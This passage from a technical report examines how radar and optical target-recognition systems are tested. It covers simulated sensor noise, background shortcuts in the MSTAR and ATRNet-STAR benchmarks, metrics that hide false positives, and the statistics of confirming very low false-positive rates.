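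NRTK's standard settings are designed for colour photographs in visible light. Infrared and radar need different parameters, and Kitware says the toolkit does not fully model the physics of every type of sensor. Researchers who test radar recognisers have mostly added noise in simpler ways.

### Noise in radar tests

Many experiments use MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public US Air Force collection of radar images of military vehicles. The images are unusually clean. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) puts their additive noise below −30 decibels (dB), which it describes as far from realistic. The paper's test used 3,671 training images, recorded with the radar looking down at 17°, and 3,203 test images recorded at 15°. It added Gaussian noise, random values that follow a bell curve, to the test images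 at signal-to-noise ratios from 10 dB to −10 dB. The signal has ten times the noise's power at 10 dB, equal power at 0 dB, and a tenth of the power at −10 dB.

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*, used 20, 15, 10, 5 and 0 dB and likewise added the noise only to the test images. Every method they compared became less accurate as the noise increased. The size of the loss is hard to interpret because the team was studying wrong labels and had deliberately mislabelled part of the training data. They also added the noise to the brightness image, but their recogniser takes a second input, a list of strong reflectors calculated from the original radar signal. If they calculated that list before adding the noise, the test left one of the recogniser's two inputs unaffected.

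In *Investigations Into Image Interpretability For Machine Learning*, a study for the US Army, Taylor, Noboa and colleagues (2023) at the research organisation MITRE varied the training set, the emulated sensor noise and the viewing geometry one at a time. In the noise experiment, they put random noise on 0%, 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the pixels in MSTAR chips and measured the share of vehicles that the model identified correctly. The targets included tanks, a howitzer, a truck and a bulldozer, and confusing one variant of the T-72 tank with another did not count as an error. Viewing geometry needs its own experiment with images recorded from other angles, because a change of angle alters which surfaces reflect the radar wave, and adding noise to an existing chip can't imitate that.

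A recogniser's accuracy can fall sharply as noise of the same type gets stronger. *New SAR target recognition based on YOLO and very deep multi-canonical correlation analysis* (2021) reports results for MSTAR images in which randomly chosen pixels were replaced with random values. The accuracy of one older method was 92% with 1% of the pixels replaced, 89% with 5%, 76% with 10% and 56% with 15%. A test that stopped at 5% would have made this method look robust. Replacing pixels resembles faulty detector elements or transmission errors more than radar noise, because it leaves the remaining pixels unchanged, whereas speckle and receiver noise affect every pixel.

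Gaussian noise affects every pixel and is a reasonable model for the receiver's thermal noise. Its strength is easy to set exactly, which helps when comparing results between papers. But it is a poor substitute for speckle, because speckle multiplies the signal instead of adding to it. The next table compares added noise (standard deviation 10) with speckle after averaging four looks, for three parts of an invented image.

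| Part of the image | Average brightness | Variation from added noise | Variation from speckle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull side of a launcher | 50 | 20% | 50% |
| Field | 10 | 100% | 50% |
| Radar shadow behind the launcher | 1 | 1,000% | 50% |

The added Gaussian noise swamps the shadow but largely spares the vehicle, whereas speckle disturbs the vehicle more and leaves the shadow dark. A shadow shows a vehicle's outline, and Taylor and colleagues tried to improve their recogniser with filtered images that might help it use the shapes of shadows. A recogniser that relies on shadows will probably perform worse in a Gaussian test than under real speckle, and one that relies on texture on the vehicle will perform better. The test is also flawed as an imitation of thermal noise alone. Receiver noise enters the radar signal before the processor calculates brightness, so noise added to the finished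 image can produce negative brightness, which no radar records.

Multiplying the image by random numbers from a Gamma distribution is closer to the physics, but the recorded image already contains speckle. In a one-look image, the brightness of a uniform field has a relative variation of 100%. Multiplying it by a second, independent one-look pattern raises this to

√((1 + 1)(1 + 1) − 1) = √3, or 173%

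which is more than ordinary speckle produces on a uniform field. A tester can avoid this by starting with an image averaged over many looks, at some cost in resolution, or by going back to the raw radar data and forming images with fewer looks.

### Cloud, speckle and misalignment

Combining a camera with a radar might protect a recogniser, since cloud blocks only the camera and speckle affects only the radar. In *Boundary-Aligned Contribution Routing for Robust Optical–SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on M4-SAR, a set of 112,174 aligned pairs of optical and radar images with six classes of object. They compared an existing detector, CFT, with a version that adds a "router", a small network that learns how much weight to give each image.

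One study simulated cloud by blending blurred white patches into the optical image. For low light and haze, it reduced brightness and contrast and added a grey veil. For speckle, it used multiplicative Gamma noise with a little Gaussian noise. For misalignment, it shifted an edge-sharpened copy of the radar image.

| Condition | mAP50 of CFT | mAP50 of CFT with router |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 65.2 | 77.6 |
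| Low light and haze | 71.4 | 79.0 |
| Speckle | 74.8 | 80.6 |
| Misalignment | 68.7 | 78.9 |

On undamaged pairs, CFT scored 87.6 after ordinary training and 74.6 after training in which one image of the pair was sometimes blank. Zhang and colleagues do not specify which version they tested on damaged pairs, but it was presumably the one with ordinary training, since otherwise speckle would have slightly improved the score. In that case, cloud lowered the score by about 22 points and speckle by about 13. One likely reason for the difference is that CFT relied more on the optical image. It scored 35.3 with the radar image blank, but only 17.9 with the optical image blank.

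The effect of misalignment is easy to overlook because both images can be sharp. A separate experiment with a simpler detector shifted the radar image by 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels. Pixels that left one edge reappeared at the opposite edge, so the image kept exactly the same pixel values. The score fell from 58.2 to 57.5, 55.8, 51.6 and 43.2. The operating envelope of a system with two sensors should therefore include a limit on alignment error. A second sensor can also increase the error without any added fault. For the CFT trained with blanks, using both images gave a larger error than using the better single image in 21% of undamaged cases.

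### Training on the test's own noise

Tests with blank images show that a score can depend strongly on whether training included the fault that appears in the test. On SpaceNet6-OTD, a set of images of oil tanks, CFT scored 19.8 with a blank optical image after ordinary training and 41.5 after training with blanks, but its score on complete pairs fell from 97.5 to 94.8. The gain applies when a camera fails completely and delivers zeros. Learning to ignore zeros may not help with clouds, which produce bright pixels.

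Simulated noise creates the same difficulty in a less obvious form. If a program always adds independent Gaussian noise of the same strength, a network trained on its output can learn to filter out that particular noise and will then do well in a test that uses the same program. The filter may not work on noise from a real camera, which may include stripes, errors shared by neighbouring pixels, or traces of compression. If it doesn't, the test will overestimate the network's performance with that camera.

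Training with noise is still worthwhile, and Kitware recommends NRTK both for this and for comparing the robustness of models. This training becomes a problem when developers use the same alterations and settings that testers later use. Testers can reduce the problem by holding back some types of noise, just as they hold back some images.

*Shifting Focus by Reliability* (2026) tests a detector that combines visible and thermal images. It increases each fault from a strength of 0 to 1 in one image while the other stays clean, then mixes faults at random, and then applies types of fault that were absent from training. All competing detectors receive the same random faults. The paper also tests detectors on three other datasets without adding faults or retraining. It describes its simulated faults as "not calibrated replicas of a specific sensor", so a detector that did well even on the unfamiliar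 faults would still need testing with a real sensor.

### How an average hides false positives

Many of the radar experiments report only accuracy on image chips that all contain a vehicle. Such a test can show that a recogniser mistakes a truck for a tank, but not that it mistakes a speckled patch of field for one. Its accuracy could therefore stay high under noise even as it produces many more false reports from empty countryside.

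Scores that combine both kinds of error can conceal the change too. Taylor and colleagues propose this measure of performance:

(1 + detections) / (1 + true targets + false alarms)

With 100 true targets, a system that finds 90 of them and raises 9 false alarms scores 91/110, or 0.83. A system that finds 99 and raises 20 false alarms scores 100/121, also 0.83. If noise or a change in the camera's settings moved a system from the first result to the second, its score would stay at 0.83 while its false alarms more than doubled.

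mAP has a different blind spot, because it depends on the order of the scores and ignores the operator's threshold. Suppose a brighter image adds 1 to every score of the invented recogniser. The order stays the same, and so does the average precision. But with the threshold still at 2.33, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 9%.

Common mAP software can also leave out false reports. In NRTK's *Demonstrating Resolution and Noise Transformations*, the detector began to report buses and traffic lights when the simulated pixels became very large, and a boat when the image had only about 3 bits per pixel. None of these classes was in the reference list. The standard calculation averages only over classes with at least one real object, so such reports need not lower the overall score. Kitware also cautions that the software may skip images without any real objects, depending on their place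 in the batch. This matters for a launcher detector because most of the countryside it searches contains no launchers.

Averaging over conditions can also hide a failure in one of them. If the false-positive rate is 1% in nine kinds of weather and 20% in the tenth, the average is 2.9%, which would pass a limit of 5%. Testers should report detection probability and false-positive rate separately for each condition, at the threshold that operators will use. One of the tests in *Shifting Focus by Reliability* comes closer to this than mAP does. It measures the share of missed objects, averaged over a stated range of 0.01 to 1 false positives per image. For a sensor that delivers one image a minute, that range is about 14 to 1,440 false reports a day.

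## Do high benchmark scores show that a system recognises the target?

High accuracy can be misleading even without sensor noise. Neural networks now classify about 99% of the vehicles in clean MSTAR images correctly, but they may be recognising either the vehicles themselves or something else that differs between the classes, such as the grass around each vehicle.

### Two public benchmarks

A benchmark is a shared dataset with a fixed test, which lets researchers compare methods. MSTAR has been the main benchmark for radar recognition since the 1990s, and more than half of the studies in the field still rely on it, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). MSTAR's standard test covers ten military vehicles. Each image shows one centred vehicle on flat grass. The radar's downward angle differed by only 2° between the training and test images, so the two sets are very similar.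 Zhou and colleagues describe MSTAR scores as close to saturation, which makes it hard to tell good methods from better ones.

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to buses and heavy trucks. The vehicles stood in a city, at a factory, in woodland, on sandstone and on bare soil. The radar pointed 15°, 30°, 45° and 60° below the horizontal (the depression angle), so its view ranged from mostly side-on at 15° to mostly overhead at 60°. The collection holds about 97,000 images, each stored in two coordinate systems.

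In the standard ATRNet-STAR test, networks train on a random 70% of the images and are tested on the other 30%. Further tests change one condition between training and testing. The table gives the highest accuracy among ten networks in each test. Random guessing would score 2.5%.

| Difference between training and test images | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
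| Polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 84.6% |
| Depression angle (trained at 15°, tested at 30° to 60°) | 43.1% |
| Scene (trained on sandstone and bare soil, tested elsewhere) | 33.6% |
| Side facing the radar (trained on a sixth of the circle) | 29.0% |

Some of the drop in performance in new scenes is unavoidable because buildings and trees hide parts of the vehicles. But the networks may also have learned to recognise the ground in the training scenes, which would not help them elsewhere.

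### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. One of its examples is a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. The network had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. This helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

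In one experiment, a network was trained on simple pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with this layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned position instead of shape. Both rules fitted the training pictures perfectly, so testing on more pictures of the same kind could not reveal which rule the network had learned.

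The standard tests on MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR have this weakness too. One way to look for a shortcut is to hide the vehicle and see whether a network can still name it. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) did this for both benchmarks with ConvNeXt-Small, a modern network first trained on photographs.

Shaya hid the vehicle by setting a square of pixels around it to zero. On MSTAR the square measured 96 by 96 pixels in an image of 128 by 128, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. Shaya hid the background by keeping a square around the vehicle and setting everything outside it to zero. The square was the same size for every vehicle, so its size could not reveal the class. Vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are off-centre, so Shaya also trained a network on the square's position alone. Each figure below is the average of three training runs.

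| What the network sees | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% |
| Position of the square only | – | 5.2% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 10% | 2.5% |

A network whose input never includes the vehicle can therefore still identify it in most of the images. The vehicle alone is also enough for a high score, so the score for whole images does not show whether a network uses the vehicle or the rest of the image.

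Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of input, so the background figures measure how much the background reveals about the class, but not how much a network uses the background when the image also includes the vehicle.

### Why the ground gives the vehicle away

Earlier work on MSTAR comes closer to measuring that use. Shaya recounts that Schumacher and Rosenbach showed in 2004 that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting clutter shared by the training and test images. *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, by Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, examined a network trained on whole images. By Shaya's account, removing the clutter cut the network's accuracy from 98% to 33%, and covering the vehicle instead cut it to 27%. The blank areas may have caused part of both drops, because the network had never seen them in training.

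Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, compared eight networks. They replaced the vehicle, its shadow and the clutter with faint noise in every combination. They then averaged how much each region's presence added to the score of the correct class, a measure called the Shapley value. Clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the total. The network with the largest share, ConvNeXt-Tiny, also had the highest test accuracy, at 98.2%.

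Li and colleagues found that the contrast between vehicle and ground differed between vehicle classes and followed the same pattern in the training and test images. All the scenes were flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the vegetation affect how strongly it reflects radar waves. When they evened out the contrast, the networks used the background clutter less, though the larger ones still picked up its texture.

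Including the background does not always raise MSTAR scores. In *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023), Dong, Han and colleagues trained two older networks on the central 40 by 40 pixels and got better results than with whole images. In Shaya's experiment, the whole image scored 0.6 points higher.

ATRNet-STAR has five scenes instead of one type of field, so it is less obvious why its background is so revealing. One likely reason is the random split. The radar recorded almost every view in four polarisations, which the benchmark treats as separate images. If Liu and colleagues drew the test set image by image, then 1 − 0.3³, or 97%, of the test images have at least one near-duplicate in the training set, showing the same vehicle on the same patch of ground. Shaya used fewer training images, which lowers the share to about 65%. A network could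 identify the vehicle in these test images by recognising where it was parked.

Shadows may also contribute. A vehicle of height h casts a radar shadow of length h / tan θ, where θ is the depression angle. At 15°, a 3-metre-tall truck casts a shadow of about 11 metres. If a pixel covers about 0.13 metres, the hidden square reaches only 5 metres from the vehicle's centre, so part of the truck's shadow remains in the "background".

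### New scenes

The clearest evidence that networks use the background even when the vehicle is visible comes from testing them in new scenes. Shaya trained ConvNeXt on sandstone and bare-soil scenes, then tested it on city, factory and woodland scenes.

| What the network sees | New images from the training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
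| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Position of the square only | 6.9% | 5.2% |

Hiding the background raised accuracy in the three new scenes by 8 points, with a gain in each. The background had helped slightly in the training scenes but caused errors in the new ones. In new scenes, the background-only network scored barely higher than the network given only the square's position. This also suggests that the background-only network did not rely mainly on shadows, since a truck's shadow should be useful in any scene where buildings and trees do not cover it.

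Hiding the background recovered only a small part of the loss. On the "vehicle only" images, accuracy still fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. Some of the remaining loss must come from trees and buildings that block the radar or add echoes. The "vehicle only" images also still contain plenty of ground, because a typical vehicle in ATRNet-STAR fits in a box of 45 by 45 pixels, about a third of the area of the 80 by 80 square that Shaya kept.

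In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the most accurate network in new scenes had also learned to separate the vehicle from its surroundings. Its accuracy was 33.6%, and no other network working from brightness images exceeded 21.6%. *Feature Disentanglement Based on Dual-Mask-Guided Slot Attention for SAR ATR Across Backgrounds* (2025) also separates target features from background features, and reports a gain of 2% over other advanced methods on MSTAR and a set of ship images. Such designs help, but an accuracy of about a third is far too low for naming vehicles.

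Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a foundation model, which is a network that learns from a large general collection before engineers adapt it to a particular task. SARATR-X learned by filling in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. On whole images, it scored about the same as ConvNeXt in both standard tests. With only the background, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR. Those scores are 4 to 6 points higher than ConvNeXt's, even though training on radar images might have been expected to make SARATR-X pay more attention to vehicles than a network that started with photographs.

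Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background, but the result shows only that it can extract more from the background when given nothing else. Learning to fill in missing parts of radar images may teach a network a lot about the texture of terrain, though Shaya did not test this explanation. In new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% on whole images and 26.1% on vehicles alone, both lower than ConvNeXt's scores. Liu and colleagues found SARATR-X slightly ahead in new scenes, so the ranking seems to depend on how each team trained the networks. Neither team found that learning from radar images solved the problem.

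### Gaps in the viewing angle

A change in depression angle alters the vehicle's own echoes as well as its shadow. To measure the effect, Shaya trained ConvNeXt on every combination of one, two or three of the four angles and tested it at the others. Each training set had 230 images per vehicle type, so that adding an angle did not add data.

Accuracy depended mainly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. It averaged 57% at a gap of 15°, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. The next table shows results for networks trained at a single angle. The figures on the diagonal come from new images at the training angle.

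| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 88% | 55% | 41% | 22% |
| 30° | 59% | 88% | 71% | 30% |
| 45° | 47% | 72% | 89% | 42% |
| 60° | 30% | 39% | 50% | 83% |

The averages hide large differences. A gap of 15° reduces performance much less between 30° and 45° than between 45° and 60°, so a developer can't assume that the same gap has the same effect at every angle.

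Training at more angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. At a gap of 15°, accuracy averaged 58% with one training angle and 56% with three. Adding a distant angle could lower accuracy. A network tested at 45° scored 71% after training at 30° alone, but 64% after training at 15° and 30°, presumably because half of its training images came from a less useful angle.

Collecting more images at the wrong angle also has limited value. Liu and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt at 15° with more than twice as many images as Shaya used. At 30°, it scored 63% and Shaya's network scored 55%, but at 60° they scored 21% and 22%. If a drone's camera will point down at 60°, its developers need training images from close to that angle.

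### When the library lacks some vehicles

A military developer will probably have images of some vehicles from many angles and of others from only a few. Shaya imitated this by giving a network images of all 40 vehicle types at one angle, but of only 30 types at a second angle, the one used for testing. Shaya ran the experiment four times, leaving out a different ten types each time, so that every type was left out once.

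| Gap between the two angles | Accuracy when the library has no type at the test angle | Accuracy for the ten missing types | Images of missing types labelled as one of the 30 | Accuracy for the 30 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° (30° to 45°) | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% | 85.6% |
| 30° (15° to 45°) | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% | 81.1% |
| 45° (15° to 60°) | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% | 68.6% |

At a gap of 45°, adding images of other vehicles at the test angle reduced accuracy for the missing types from 22.4% to 9.0%. The network assigned 89.5% of their images to the 30 types it had seen at that angle, whereas random guessing would have assigned 75%. Shaya suggests that the network learned to treat the steep view as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30. This would be another shortcut, based on the viewing angle instead of the ground.

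An operator might not notice the problem, because the network does much better on the other 30 types. If only one type in 40 lacked images at the test angle and the rest scored as in the bottom row, overall accuracy would be about 67%, less than two points below the score for the rest.

The result suggests that a network could mistake civilian vehicles for military ones. For example, a developer might have images of an opponent's launcher from every angle but images of farm tractors only from 15°. When a drone looks down on a tractor at 60°, the network may tend to label it as one of the vehicles it has seen from above, which could include the launcher. Shaya's vehicles were all civilian, so the experiment does not measure how often this would happen with a military library.

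A vehicle that is missing from the library at every angle is a harder problem, because none of the available labels is correct. Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) write in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* that existing recognisers are built on the assumption that the classes in use will be the same as those in training, and have not been robust to unknown ones. SAIP's classifier had the same problem with the HMMWV utility vehicle.

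Shaya calls such errors confident misidentifications, but the experiment reported only which labels the network chose, not its confidence scores. The network also had no "unknown" label to choose. High confidence is still plausible because, as *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) notes, a typical confidence score only compares the known classes with one another.

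Shaya proposes a safeguard that uses the depression angle, which radar operators normally know. For each vehicle that the object might be, the software would calculate the gap between that angle and the nearest angle at which the library includes the vehicle, and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The software would have to check every plausible vehicle, including those it ranked low. If it checked only the vehicle it had chosen, it would usually find no gap, because it tends to choose vehicles that the library includes at that angle. The safeguard would also miss a vehicle that is not in the library.

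### What to report with an accuracy figure

Shaya worked alone and tested two large networks, each with one training method, plus a small network that showed the same background effect on MSTAR. The code is public, so others can repeat the work. The low scores in new scenes agree with those of Liu and colleagues. All the experiments used cut-out images of single vehicles, so they did not measure false reports from empty ground. Shaya also used only the brightness of the radar images and discarded the rest of the signal.

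None of this is evidence about classified systems, whose developers may have built far larger libraries with more scenes and angles, or may already test for shortcuts. A high score on a public benchmark does not show that they have done either.

Shaya recommends that researchers publish the first four results in this table next to any accuracy figure. The last two follow from the experiments with new scenes and missing vehicles.

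| Result to report | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| Accuracy with only the background, and the size of the hidden area | Clues to the class in the ground, or in shadows outside the hidden area |
| Accuracy with only the vehicle | Loss of accuracy caused by the background |
| Accuracy with only the position of the hidden area, if vehicles are off-centre | Clues from where the vehicle sits in the image |
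| Gap to the nearest training angle, and whether the amount of training data stayed the same | Scores that hold only near the training angles |
| Accuracy in scenes that were absent from training | Dependence on familiar ground |
| Labels given to vehicles missing from the library | Unfamiliar vehicles reported as known ones |

The researchers should also avoid splitting images of a vehicle parked in one place between the training and test data. Otherwise, near-identical images in both sets can raise every score in the table except those from new scenes.

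The controls with hidden areas need only two extra training runs for each test, or three if vehicles are off-centre. A military buyer may be unable to retrain a contractor's network, but can still park the same vehicles on new ground and compare the scores. The buyer can also run the recogniser on images of the original sites after the vehicles leave. If it still labels empty grass as a launcher, it has probably learned to identify the launcher by the grass around it.

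## How many tests would show that false positives are rare?

Suppose the buyer tests a launcher-detection system on images of 300 sites without a launcher, and it reports none. The observed false-positive rate is zero, but the true rate is probably higher. A system that wrongly reports a launcher at one site in a thousand would still make no errors on 300 sites about three times out of four.

### The rule of three

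Let p be the true false-positive rate, and suppose the trials are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of n trials without a false positive is then

(1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%, so a system with a 1% false-positive rate would rarely manage 300 clean trials. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean test is 5%:

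(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The result is called the rule of three, and *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial* (Scholz, 2007) recommends it for 100 trials or more. By this rule, 300 trials without a false positive support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and 30,000 such trials support a claim that it is below 0.01%. The rule is common in medicine, where *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering et al., 1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever a publication reports no complications.

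The 95% means that if testers applied the rule to many systems, the bound would be too low for at most 5% of them. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Two reports can give different "95%" limits for the same clean test, because the two-sided interval that the University of York describes puts 2.5% in the upper tail and so uses 3.7 instead of 3.

If some trials produce false positives, the exact bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing x or fewer errors in n trials is 5%:

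Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to x

The spreadsheet formula BETAINV(0.95, x + 1, n − x) gives the upper bound for x errors in n trials. In an example by Scholz, 12 errors in 1,600 trials give an observed rate of 0.75% and an upper bound of 1.21%. In the earlier invented test, 9 false positives among 900 non-targets give an exact upper bound of 1.7% and a corresponding lower bound of 0.5%.

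Testers can therefore allow a few errors if they run more trials. The last column of the table shows why they might want to.

| False positives allowed | Trials for a bound of 1% | Trials for a bound of 0.01% | Chance that a system with half the permitted rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 470 | 47,000 | 32% |
| 2 | 630 | 63,000 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,050 | 105,000 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,700 | 170,000 | 76% |

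A test that allows no errors needs the fewest trials to confirm an excellent system, but it rejects most systems that are only twice as good as required. STAT T&E COE (2013), a US military centre for test statistics, criticises a popular rule for reliability tests for the same reason. Under that rule, testers run equipment for three times the required average time between failures and accept it if it fails no more than once. Equipment twice as reliable as required would fail this test 44% of the time.

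A system whose false-positive rate is close to the limit needs far more trials. According to *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, when the true rate is 1%, an inspector needs 29,799 trials to get an expected upper bound of 1.1%.

The same method works for false alarms per square kilometre, with the Poisson distribution in place of the binomial. The 90% interval for SAIP's 3 false alarms in 30 km² runs from 0.03 to 0.26 per square kilometre. Over 140,000 km² a day, that is about 3,800 to 36,000 false reports daily.

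### Ten thousand frames, 198 trials

These calculations assume independent trials, and test sets usually contain far fewer independent trials than images. *Sampling Strategies for Efficient Training of Deep Learning Object Detection Algorithms* (2025) describes successive frames of a video as highly correlated and redundant, because the objects moved slowly relative to the camera's rate of 30 frames a second. If a recogniser mistakes a barn for a target in one frame, it will probably do so in the next.

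A standard formula from survey statistics converts such frames into an equivalent number of independent trials:

n_eff = m · k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

where m is the number of clips, k is the number of frames in each, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same clip. For 100 clips of 100 frames with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 10,000 / 50.5, or about 198.

| Correlation within a clip | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound if all 10,000 frames are clean |
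|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 198 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

Longer clips barely help. With a correlation of 0.5 between frames in the same clip, a million frames from 100 clips would count as only about 200 independent trials. Testers need more clips, preferably from different places and days, since 100 clips of one farm may all include the same barn.

A test without errors also gives no information about the correlation between frames, because every frame has the same result. Testers then have to borrow a value from an earlier test or, more cautiously, count each clip as one trial. If there are errors, they can calculate intervals by resampling whole episodes instead of single frames, as *Population-Scalable Multi-Agent World Modeling across Scene Geometries* (2026) does, to preserve the dependence within each episode.

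Ignoring dependence between comparisons can make the lowest measurable error rate seem far too small. *The P-DESTRE* (2020), which introduces a set of drone videos of pedestrians, counts more than 600 billion possible comparisons between images of people. It treats recognition errors as independent trials and concludes that the data could measure error rates as low as about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. But about 1.1 million images are enough to form that many pairs, so each image would appear in about a million comparisons, and many of the images are successive frames of the same person.

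### Six hundred combinations

The average false-positive rate can be low even if the system fails in one condition, so each condition needs its own bound. Suppose the launcher-finder has to work in 5 kinds of weather, at 10 viewing angles, with 4 sensors, and against 3 kinds of decoy, which makes 600 combinations. If testers run 300 trials spread across these combinations and see no false positives, they have bounded the average rate at 1% but left at least half of the combinations untested.

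To bound the rate at 1% in each of the 600 combinations, testers need 300 clean trials per combination, or 180,000 in total. Even a good recogniser would probably fail some of the 600 tests. If its true rate were 0.1% in every combination, it would produce at least one false positive in about 155 of them. Drug safety specialists face the same problem when they divide patients by age and sex. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies to these subgroups, where n is the number of patients in the subgroup.

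Designed experiments reduce the number of combinations to test. A pairwise design includes every pair of settings, such as fog with a 60° angle, at least once. Here, 50 combinations are enough, which reduces the number of trials from 180,000 to 15,000. The design assumes that every serious failure depends on only one or two settings. If a failure requires a particular angle, weather and decoy together, there is only a one-in-three chance that the 50 combinations include all three at once.

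Testers can also fit a statistical model to all the results together. A logistic regression might describe the false-positive rate p in any combination as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = base + weather + angle + sensor + decoy

This model has 19 numbers to estimate instead of 600 separate rates, so a trial in fog helps estimate the effect of fog at every angle. It assumes that fog multiplies the odds of a false positive by the same factor at 15° as at 60°. Adding a term for every pair of settings relaxes that assumption but raises the count to 126. The model also can't estimate the effect of fog if the system produced no false positives.

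Recording the recogniser's scores, and not just whether each one crossed the threshold, avoids that difficulty. *Estimating Instrument Performance* (Lu, 2020), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, notes that a model that fits such measurements well can estimate a probability more precisely from fewer tests. Suppose 100 non-targets have an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 4.26. None of them crosses it, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the false positive rate. If the scores follow a bell curve, the estimated rate is 0.001%. If they follow an exponential distribution with the same average and spread, which has a longer tail, it is 0.5%, about 500 times higher. A hundred scores would be enough to tell these two distributions apart, but not two that differ only far out in the tail, where the threshold lies.

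Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, propose combining evidence from models and tests of differing realism. This could make many test flights unnecessary, but it requires a known relationship between results from the less realistic tests and the more realistic ones. If a system passes 100,000 independent simulated trials and 300 field trials without error, the simulation supports an upper bound of 0.003% on the error rate for simulated images, while the field trials alone support a bound of only 1% for real images.

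### Why very low rates are out of reach

A sensor that searches a large area needs an extremely low false-positive rate. SAIP's designers had in mind 140,000 km² a day, which is 1.4 billion tiles of 10 by 10 metres. One false report a day would be a rate of one in 1.4 billion. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take three days of imagery without a false report, plus ground truth for 420,000 km², an area larger than Germany. Even this would be too little, because neighbouring tiles are not independent.

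Software engineers faced the same problem with aircraft controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testers running ten copies day and night would wait 114,155 years on average for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

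Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't shorten testing enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that pace continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that frequent faults tend to show up before rare ones. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

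Using a second program to check the first helps less if both make the same errors. Two recognisers that each have a false-positive rate of 1% will agree on a false report for only 0.01% of non-targets if they err independently, but for 1% if they err on the same non-targets. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are harder than others, even for programs written by different teams. To show that two recognisers rarely fail together, testers would have to measure the joint failures directly, which again takes a very large test.

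Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that work slowly but that testers can run quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, a program that receives one input a month would need about 16 days to reach its first expected failure, compared with 1.14 million years for one that receives ten inputs a second. A recogniser partly fits this exception, because a computer can process recorded images much faster than a drone collects them, but independent images with reliable ground truth are scarce. If one label in 10,000 is wrong, testers can't distinguish a false-positive rate of 0.01% from mistakes in the labels. Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* that, for software in general, cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests possible, so doubts about the test equipment and the means of judging the answers matter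 more.

### What prior evidence can add

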